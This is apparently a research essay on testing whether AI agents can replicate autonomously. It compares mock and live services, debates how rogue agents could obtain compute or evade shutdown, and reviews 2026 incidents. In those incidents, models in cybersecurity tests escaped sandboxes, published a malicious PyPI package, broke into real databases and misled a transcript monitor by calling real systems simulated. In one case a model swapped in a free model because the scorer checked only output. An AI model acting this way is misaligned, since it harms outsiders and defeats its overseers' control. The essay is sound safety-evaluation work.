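How suspicious a transfer of that size looks would depend on the network. It would stand out in an ordinary office, but a machine with data-centre processors is more likely to belong to a company that routinely moves large model files. Some of Palisade's agents avoided the transfer by downloading the weights from Hugging Face. Smaller models also attract less attention because their files are smaller. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes when stored at four bits per weight, although this much compression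 can make it less capable. The size argument is therefore strong against an agent copying a huge model between office computers, but much weaker against a small model spreading among machine-learning servers.

A METR finding adds support to the criticism that these tests are too easy. According to 80,000 Hours, METR found that agents were much weaker when they couldn't make many small attempts and improve through quick feedback. They then made errors of judgement that a competent person would probably have avoided. Simplified tests usually allow this kind of trial and error. A planted flaw stays open after a failed attack, and the agent can learn what to fix from an error message. A real bank, by contrast, might reject an application without giving a reason and treat the next one with more suspicion.

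This suggests that simplified tests may overstate agents' chances even when each step looks realistic. AISI also judged that models able to pass many of its simplified tasks would probably fail in real conditions. But the size of any overstatement is unknown, because nobody has published a comparison of the same agent on a simplified replication test and on the real services that the test imitates.

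### The 2024 debate over stopping purchases

Other researchers worry that the real obstacles are too weak. Much of the argument took place in 2024, in the comments on a forum post about autonomous replication. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that researchers and policymakers were neglecting the danger and called for a nonproliferation treaty.

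Segerie argued that if a processor costs $1 an hour, the main question is whether an agent can keep earning $1 an hour on its own. If it can, the number of copies could grow exponentially, though Segerie expected it to level off eventually. Segerie also argued that restarting every cloud provider's machines would not get rid of such an agent, because people could relaunch it and it could lie dormant on home computers.

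In *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, a similar collection of posts, former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo found this scenario unconvincing for AI systems of roughly human ability. Rogue agents would have to keep evading people trying to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies while using far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would also have to fool law enforcement.

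Ngo thought that if an agent made money through crime and spent it on legitimately rented machines, stopping the crimes would be hard but blocking the payments for computing power would be relatively easy. Greenblatt disagreed, saying that to lock down legitimate computing power, governments would have to stop people from buying or renting machines with eight H100 processors, which are a standard product. Greenblatt guessed that a very large model might take up five terabytes when compressed, which would fit on 8 to 12 such machines.

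A model split across machines needs a fast connection between them, because each machine holds some of the model's layers and must pass an intermediate result to the next machine for every token. Wijk considered a ten-terabyte model spread over 20 machines and estimated that, if each token required sending 32 kilobytes, a link of one gigabyte per second could carry at most about 30,000 tokens a second. At half that rate, the processors would run at about 20–25% of their capacity. Wijk called this borderline but probably workable, and warned that other model designs or worse connections could make the limit much more severe.

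The cost of this set-up matters more to the dispute than the network does. Twenty machines contain 160 H100s, which would cost $400–640 an hour at Palisade's prices, or roughly $10,000–15,000 a day. A provider's sales staff would probably notice a customer spending that much, which supports Ngo's argument. By 2026, however, a model small enough to run on one A100, at $24–48 a day, could break into a server and copy itself there. A provider would have much less reason to look closely at a customer spending so little.

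Wijk thought it would be hard to keep rogue agents from getting hardware in any case. Many gaming and data-centre graphics processors around the world are untracked, and Wijk knew of many places to buy or rent them with minimal know-your-customer checks. An agent could hire people to buy cards in shops, have orders delivered through intermediaries, or recruit people to set up fake AI start-ups. It could then place the hardware in ordinary office buildings or with data-centre operators who ask few questions. To survive police attention, it could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, much as insurgent groups and hacker networks do.

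Another participant said they had rented three machines with eight H100s each the week before without any identity (KYC) check. They still had to pay, and at Palisade's prices the 24 GPUs would cost $60–96 an hour.

If lenient providers are easy to find, a realistic imitation of AWS or Google Cloud could make renting look harder than it is, because an agent needs only one provider to accept it. The opposite complaint usually applies to the mock services discussed earlier, that their approval rules are too lenient. Which complaint is right depends on how many lenient providers there are and how much computing capacity they have available, and the participants had no figures for either.

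Most of Wijk's other routes depend on people, such as shoppers, delivery agents or the founders of a fake company. Tests that supply a machine instead of requiring a purchase leave out the work of recruiting and managing these people. An agent that can't pass a bank's identity check might still get hardware by paying someone who can. Under a strict definition, this would no longer be replication without human help, but that would make little difference to anyone trying to shut the agent down.

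Segerie also doubted that KYC checks would be enough, because an agent could hide on laptops and cooperate with some humans. Donald Hobson, another participant, thought that agents good at hacking could steal more computing power than the AI companies had. Ngo replied to Segerie that much depended on scale, since an operation using millions of dollars' worth of computing power would give the authorities many ways to find it, and more workers would make it easier to detect.

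One participant raised an economic obstacle that most tests leave out. Companies can also run profitable agents while keeping control of them, and competition between these companies would push the price of AI services down towards the cost of the computing power. A rogue agent selling the same services would then have no surplus to spend on copies. The argument is weaker for an agent that steals or commits fraud, because it doesn't have to match the market price.

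Ngo and Wijk were partly answering different questions. Ngo mainly considered what the world could do if it tried, and argued that a world able to pause AI development could also throttle rogue agents. Wijk described a world much like the present one, and claimed only that agents of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely. Wijk accepted that society could deny rogue agents most of the supply of processors, and did not claim that they could get even 5% of it.

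Greenblatt took a position between these. Greenblatt thought powerful AI systems loose in the world might make a serious attempt to slow AI development about 20% less likely to work, and considered this a significant harm even if the systems never caught up with the companies.

The threshold for success in a replication test depends on the danger its designers have in mind. One copy on a cheap rented server would matter to designers worried about a persistent nuisance, but those worried about agents that rival AI companies would need to see whether an agent could obtain hundreds or thousands of processors without attracting attention. No replication test has come close to that scale.

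### Agents that use someone else's model

Participants in a 2026 forum discussion challenged the assumption that a replicating agent needs processors at all. They discussed agents built with programs such as OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that can run on an ordinary computer and send requests to a commercial model. A handful of files containing its instructions and memories distinguish such an agent from others. To reproduce, it could copy those files to a cheap server, download the scaffold from a public website and connect to the same model through an API.

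Participants called these agents "personality self-replicators". They don't steal or install weights, so the tests by Pan and colleagues and by Palisade would not measure their ability to spread. A model could fail to transfer 119 gigabytes and still copy a few text files. So the first premise of the rule-out argument is false for almost every test of installing a model.

The purchase route becomes shorter and needs no GPU quota, but the agent still needs an API account, a working payment method and an income. Its bills could be high, since Bottleneck Labs' seven agents each used $133 of inference a day, several times the daily rent of an A100.

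The model provider can also cut the agent off. The person who proposed the idea expected this to limit early outbreaks, because only a few companies offered models good enough for long tasks. The same person estimated the chance of serious harm in 2026 at below 20%, not counting scams started by humans. Another participant, who ran an OpenClaw agent for research, found it too passive to be much of a threat because it kept asking for permission and often failed to follow instructions.

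Both participants expected the danger to grow as open-weight models improved, since an agent could then switch to a model that no company could turn off. Zhou and Freeman's experiment with imitation Android devices, in which an open-weight model directed the spread, suggests that turning off a company's model is already becoming a weaker defence. To run the new model, however, the agent would again need its own processors or access to someone else's.

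### The changing role of the tests

Ngo argued in 2024 that autonomous replication was originally a benchmark that was easier to measure than more serious dangers and roughly correlated with them, but that people had come to treat it as a threat in its own right. Greenblatt called it a reasonable threshold for roughly bounding danger, since a system that could not replicate probably could not do most directly dangerous things on its own. Ngo accepted that an inability to replicate would rule out most danger, but only because replication was a low bar, since more plausible threats would require expert or superhuman hacking.

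An easy test is useful until models pass it. A company that has tied its safeguards to the test must then either apply them or explain why the pass doesn't count. The stubs make this decision harder, because passing with a supplied account doesn't show whether the agent could have obtained one itself.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened the link between replication ability and stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first treated replication as a trigger for its third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, so a model capable of it needed stricter safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the trigger with a checkpoint that called only for a closer look, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the ASL-3 capability thresholds.

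OpenAI made a similar change in one step in April 2025 by moving replication from a category whose ratings could delay a release to a research category.

These changes don't show that replication became less likely. Palisade's tests found large improvements across models released between 2025 and 2026, when both companies reduced replication's role. Ngo's argument may explain the change. If replication was mainly a proxy, a company could reasonably replace replication tests with direct tests of hacking and AI research. That reasoning is less convincing for open-weight models, because their developers can't withdraw a copy after release and an agent can run the weights without stealing them.

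The change also affects realism. When a release depends on a test, the company has a reason to pay for a good imitation of a bank or to examine every doubtful pass. It has less reason to do so for a research category, even though simplified tests are now least informative for the strongest models.

### Agents already inside AI companies

METR has since turned to agents that don't need to rent anything. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses whether AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". Wijk, who had conceded in 2024 that replication tests didn't cover harm done with a developer's own access, led the work with Ajeya Cotra.

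The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against investigation and shutdown.

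An agent working for an employee of an AI company often has that employee's permissions. According to 80,000 Hours, agents could take roughly as much computing power as their user can access, set up machines to run other agents, and hide this from casual oversight. The employee already has an account and the company pays the bill, so the agent doesn't have to sign up, pass an identity check, pay or find income. One route that METR's researcher found inside Anthropic could have supplied enough computing power for about one copy of a frontier model.

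In this setting, giving the agent an account is realistic, because a real agent would have one too. Much of the dispute over mock banks and lenient cloud providers therefore doesn't apply. The test still has to reproduce the company's permissions and safeguards accurately, and these differ between companies. At Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, two people have to approve access to the weights, so one employee's permissions would not be enough for an agent to copy its own model.

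METR dealt with this partly by working on a company's real systems. Its researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a malicious Claude could start a rogue deployment. He took the part of the AI, whereas in METR's 2023 phishing task a person had answered as the human victim. Rein's findings are good evidence of which openings existed, but a model might not find or use them, so METR also needed to test the models themselves.

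Such an agent may also have an ordinary reason to look for more resources. 80,000 Hours describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.6 was given a password for an account with access to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but the account had run out of credit. Opus noted that the instructions called for GPT-3.5 but that the scorer would check only the output, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. This is far from setting up a rogue deployment, but it shows how a limit on a supplied account can lead an agent to outside services without aiming to replicate.

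In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. The study's independence was limited because companies could redact what they had shared and could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of their private information. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Because a company with worse results could have withdrawn, the report is weaker as reassurance than as a warning.

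The conclusion about robustness may not last, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. A deployment that relies on company machines still ends when the company finds it and turns the machines off. To survive that, the agents would again have to buy or steal computing power elsewhere, or persuade someone to provide it.

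## What testing on live services would require

In a live test, an agent would apply to a real phone company, bank or cloud provider and accept its decision. The agent would face secret fraud checks, delays, accounts that close a week later, and strangers with no reason to help, all of which mocks mostly lack. But those strangers probably wouldn't know they were dealing with an AI system. In 2026, agents in several cybersecurity tests ended up on real services, although the tests weren't meant to study signup. Their runs show how agents cope with real obstacles and how easily a live test can go wrong.

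### What the agents met

The most detailed example is in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 was trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. The email provider required a phone number, which cost money. The model tried several ways to get money, but all failed. It then found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked and opened the PyPI account.

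This is close to the first row of the purchase route, a step that tests skip entirely when they supply an account. In a later analysis, Anthropic (2026) divided the run into 1,881 actions. The model spent about a quarter of the run, roughly actions 85 to 560, on email providers, phone numbers and money.

The obstacles on live services therefore slowed the model a great deal but didn't stop it, because it needed only one lenient provider. A cloud company that requires a valid card might have stopped it, since the model never got any money. This was a single run, and the model wasn't trying to rent a server, so the result can't establish whether such obstacles would stop a model that was.

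Simple signups were even less of an obstacle in the test that AISI disclosed in August. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, GPT-5.6 Sol got past four CAPTCHAs and registered accounts with six internet-address and tunnelling providers. But none of them is a bank, and the result doesn't show how the agent would fare against a KYC check.

The incidents also show what happens after an apparent success. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. One of them leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's database. Defences elsewhere were weaker. Anthropic's first disclosure covered break-ins at three unnamed organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the break-in.

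Another Claude model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and eventually broke into one company's web application. This is roughly comparable to the illustrative figure used earlier, one suitable server in 10,000. But the model wasn't looking for graphics processors, and a scan is not a thorough attempt to break into each target.

Live services also make repeated runs harder to interpret, because later agents may inherit accounts that earlier ones opened. AISI reports that in its July test, one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An evaluator can reset a mock bank between attempts, but only the owner of a public website can fully remove the accounts opened there.

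### How the tests reached real people

The two sets of incidents had different causes:

| | Tests disclosed by Anthropic | Test disclosed by AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that affected outsiders | Seven, with four Claude models | Ten of 122: nine of 43 with Mythos 5, one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose, so that agents could download tools |
| Instructions | The model was in a simulation with no internet access | No ban on using the internet to approach people |
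| Discovery | A search of old transcripts | An alert about unusual network traffic |

Irregular, an outside company, built the environments for Anthropic's tests, and each company misunderstood what the other had sealed off. The earliest of the four incidents dates from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, so a test that everyone involved believed was simulated was partly live for months.

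In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept describing real systems as part of the exercise. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the PyPI run one at a time. The copies classed 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems, while the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the run itself. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

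AISI blamed the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task, and a faulty prompt that sometimes made the task look impossible. It also blamed the fact that nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone or was watching the runs as they happened. AISI doesn't think the faulty prompt explains everything, since some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

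Some outside commentators put more weight on the set-up. The software developer Willison (2026) called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled safety filters. Schneier (2026) read AISI's prompt and thought the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any (*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*).

The set-up clearly mattered, but so did the model. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably inflated, because the program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But even a rate far below 31% would be too high for a test involving members of the public. Switching to another developer's model might not help, since Järviniemi and colleagues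 found similar problems in models from several providers.

Both organisations stopped some of their testing. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and revised how it designs tests. It then resumed most of the work.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions for restarting them. Evaluators should cut off internet access by default and check that it is off before every test. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, state what is out of bounds, and use a monitor that ends any run that goes out of bounds. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must first determine whether they could reliably detect and stop an agent that goes out of bounds. A cybersecurity-style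 replication test on live services would need this exception to the internet cutoff.

### Keeping an agent inside a live test

Clear instructions don't reliably keep a model within scope. Anthropic replayed parts of the PyPI run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A signup that involves waiting for a bank could take hundreds of turns, so the model could be acting long after it last saw the instruction.

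The evaluator therefore has to enforce the limits outside the model. It could restrict the agent's network connection to companies that had agreed to take part, and its email to people who had enrolled. These restrictions also limit what the test can find, because an agent that thinks of using another provider can't try it.

Monitoring has a similar weakness if the monitor relies on the agent's explanation. One of Anthropic's monitors, which checks transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI run because it relied on the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. A live test should have at least one monitor that has no access to the agent's reasoning, and that monitor has to work in real time, because a later warning can't stop an email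 that has already been sent.

Live signup also conflicts with the advice to set only solvable tasks, because an agent has no honest way to pass a real identity check in its own name. Anthropic and AISI both warn that tasks like this push agents towards breaking the rules. Evaluators could address this by accepting stopping as a valid result. The agent could report that it needs a document it can't legitimately get, and the evaluator would record how far it had come. This would safely measure the honest part of signup, but it would provide little evidence about an agent willing to commit fraud.

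Sealed tests are not perfectly safe either. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), OpenAI later reported another case, in which its models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that shared a fictional company's name. A test with mock services at least starts with a barrier between the agent and the public. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". A live test can meet that standard only if the agent is blocked from reaching anything except the agreed services.

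### Consent, contracts and identity papers

An evaluator that is willing to risk its own money still can't accept risks on behalf of a stranger. The software maintainer in AISI's test never agreed to take part, and a later apology can't substitute for that agreement. AISI contacted the affected parties and worked with GitHub, the software-hosting site where the attack took place, to remove what the agents had left and notify the users involved.

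GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. An evaluator who planned a live signup under an invented name would probably break a provider's terms knowingly. The provider could give permission, but if signup also needs a bank card and a phone number, the bank and the phone company would have to agree too.

Identity papers are harder, because a company's permission can't make a forged document legal. In the UK, the Identity Documents Act 2010 makes it an offence to possess a false passport or driving licence without a reasonable excuse, and research may not count as one. Lending the agent a volunteer's real papers avoids forgery, but the bank would then be opening an account for someone other than its real user. Agents may also use real people's identities without permission. Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and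 UK reveal* that the fake accounts in AISI's test were based on real people.

Mistakes can bring legal trouble even if nobody intended harm. PBS reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for information and joined 14 others in asking the company to preserve its records. An evaluator with less money than OpenAI might rule out a live test because of that risk alone.

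### Designs between a mock and a live test

Several designs would make some of the friction real while keeping strangers out of the test, or at least limiting the damage:

| Design | What becomes real | What stays simulated | Who must consent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's staging system | Forms, error messages, the order of steps | Fraud decisions, payment, later review | The provider | Proposal |
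| A test agreed with a provider's fraud team | Screening, delays, account closures | The applicant's identity and any legal consequences | The provider, any bank or phone company involved, and the owner of any real identity | Proposal |
| Capped spending on real accounts | Prices, sellers, customers, account closures | Opening the account and earning the first money | The account holder, the companies whose terms apply, and anyone the agent approaches | Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs have done it |
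| Consenting participants | Human judgement, slow or missing replies | The choice of target and some of the stakes | Each participant, and anyone the agent imitates | METR did part of it |
| Replayed fraud decisions | The rule a company used in the past | Device checks, later closures, staff who adapt | The company, and perhaps past applicants | Proposal |

A staging system is a private copy of a service that a company uses to try out changes before release. It would solve the problem of broken or oversimplified pages, since the pages are the company's own. It would do much less to test the approval decisions behind those pages. Payment companies, for example, commonly offer developers a test mode in which special card numbers produce a fixed approval or refusal, and no bank is involved. An agent could complete every page in test mode without showing that a bank would give it a card.

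An agreement with a provider's fraud team would produce the most useful evidence, because the agent would face the provider's real screening. A few managers would keep a list of the test accounts so that they could close them at the end. The staff who review applications would not know which ones came from an agent, because they would look harder than usual if they did. The test would also need ordinary people to apply at the same time, for comparison. If a provider turned down 60% of agents, that would be stronger evidence that its screening stops agents in particular if it turned down 5% of ordinary new customers than if it turned down 50%.

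The provider might want to keep the results private, since a high pass rate would reveal a weakness. A bank may also have a legal duty to report suspicious applications, which its fraud team can't waive. METR's three weeks inside Anthropic are a partial precedent, because Anthropic let METR look for weaknesses in its real systems. But a person played the role of the AI, and nobody had to get past a signup check.

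Capped spending is the easiest of the five to arrange, and evaluators have already tried it. Bottleneck Labs, for example, could lose at most $2,100 on its seven agents, beyond the cost of inference. The cap limits the evaluator's losses but does little to protect anyone else. One of those agents spammed hundreds of job seekers, which costs almost nothing, and Mythos 5 got into a company's database after failing to get any money. Tests therefore need a limit on contacts as well as spending.

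In METR's test, a student agreed to be the target, but an overseer wrote the replies. A fuller test with consenting participants would enrol a few dozen people, let the agent email only them, and have them answer or ignore its messages during an ordinary working week. The agent would then face real silences and delays, which an attentive overseer can't easily reproduce. The participants would still be more alert than strangers, for the reasons given earlier.

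Replaying past decisions could work in two ways. The simpler way is to match the agent's application to a similar old one and return the same answer. The other is to run the new application through the company's stored fraud rules, which is better because few past applicants will have looked much like an AI agent. Both would keep the rules fixed, so models would be easier to compare than on a live service. The company would probably have to run the test itself to keep its rules and its customers' data private.

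Replay works less well for testing what happens after approval. A company knows how the accounts it opened turned out, but has no such history for applications it refused. If an agent's application resembles a refused one, the records can't show how long the account would have lasted.

None of these designs requires the agent to copy itself on a live service. An evaluator could end the live part as soon as an account opens, then measure installation on a sealed machine. Suppose an agent opened an account in 2 of 20 live attempts and installed a working copy in 80% of sealed runs. Multiplying the two success rates gives an estimated 8% chance of doing both. With so few live attempts, the true chance of getting an account could be from about 1% to 32%, so the combined chance could be from 1% to 25%. Even this wide range is much more informative than the 80% alone. The estimate is valid only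 if the provider wouldn't close the account during installation.

Better mocks can also include defences that react to what the model does. UK AISI says that its cybersecurity environments don't penalise a model for setting off alerts, so a success doesn't show that the model could beat a well-defended system. It plans to build environments with active monitoring and real-time response. A mock bank could similarly freeze an account after suspicious behaviour, without putting any outsider at risk.

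### What a test report should disclose

The easiest improvement is to list every resource supplied to the agent, including all accounts, keys, machines, identities and sums of money. The list should include help that is easy to overlook, such as a quota someone raised in advance or an email address with a long history, and record who paid for inference. Without these details, a phrase like "the agent had cloud access" could describe either a bare account or a running server with a graphics processor.

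The Anthropic incidents are a reason to also report how the evaluator checked that the environment matched its description. In those incidents, the prompts said the machines had no internet access, but they did. The people who ran the test did not know that some runs were partly live, and a reader of the score could not have known either.

A test report would need to count and describe the human interventions, and give a separate score for the runs that had none. Interventions include rewriting a refusal, restarting a stuck agent, answering as a customer, approving a payment and rejecting a success that the automatic grader had accepted. A fraud manager closing a test account early also counts.

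The most useful disclosure is the score with and without each stub, though removing stubs one at a time can mislead. Mythos 5 needed money only because it lacked a phone number. An agent with either one might get the other, or manage without it. Here are invented results for a test of opening an account:

| What the evaluator supplied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Phone number and money | 80% |
| Phone number only | 70% |
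| Money only | 60% |
| Neither | 5% |

In this example, taking away only the money lowers the agent's success rate from 80% to 70%, and taking away only the phone number lowers it to 60%, so each seems to help only a little. If the two effects were independent, an agent with neither would succeed about 53% of the time (0.8 × 0.875 × 0.75), but it succeeds 5% of the time. Testing every combination of four stubs would take 16 versions of the test. Six would catch the worst surprises: one with everything supplied, four with a single stub missing, and one with nothing supplied.

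Some of those versions will be illegal or unsafe to run. In those cases, the report should mark the stub as "not measured" and give the success rate from then on as conditional on reaching that point. Readers can calculate such rates from Palisade's counts of how many runs reached each milestone.

Evaluators have reasons to withhold some details. AISI keeps its high-risk tasks secret, and Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the companies its models had attacked. But AISI published its exact prompt, which Schneier contrasted with what OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed up to August, and Anthropic then released the transcript of the PyPI run. A list of stubs reveals far less than that prompt or transcript, since knowing that an evaluator supplied a verified account and $500 doesn't help anyone get past a bank's checks.
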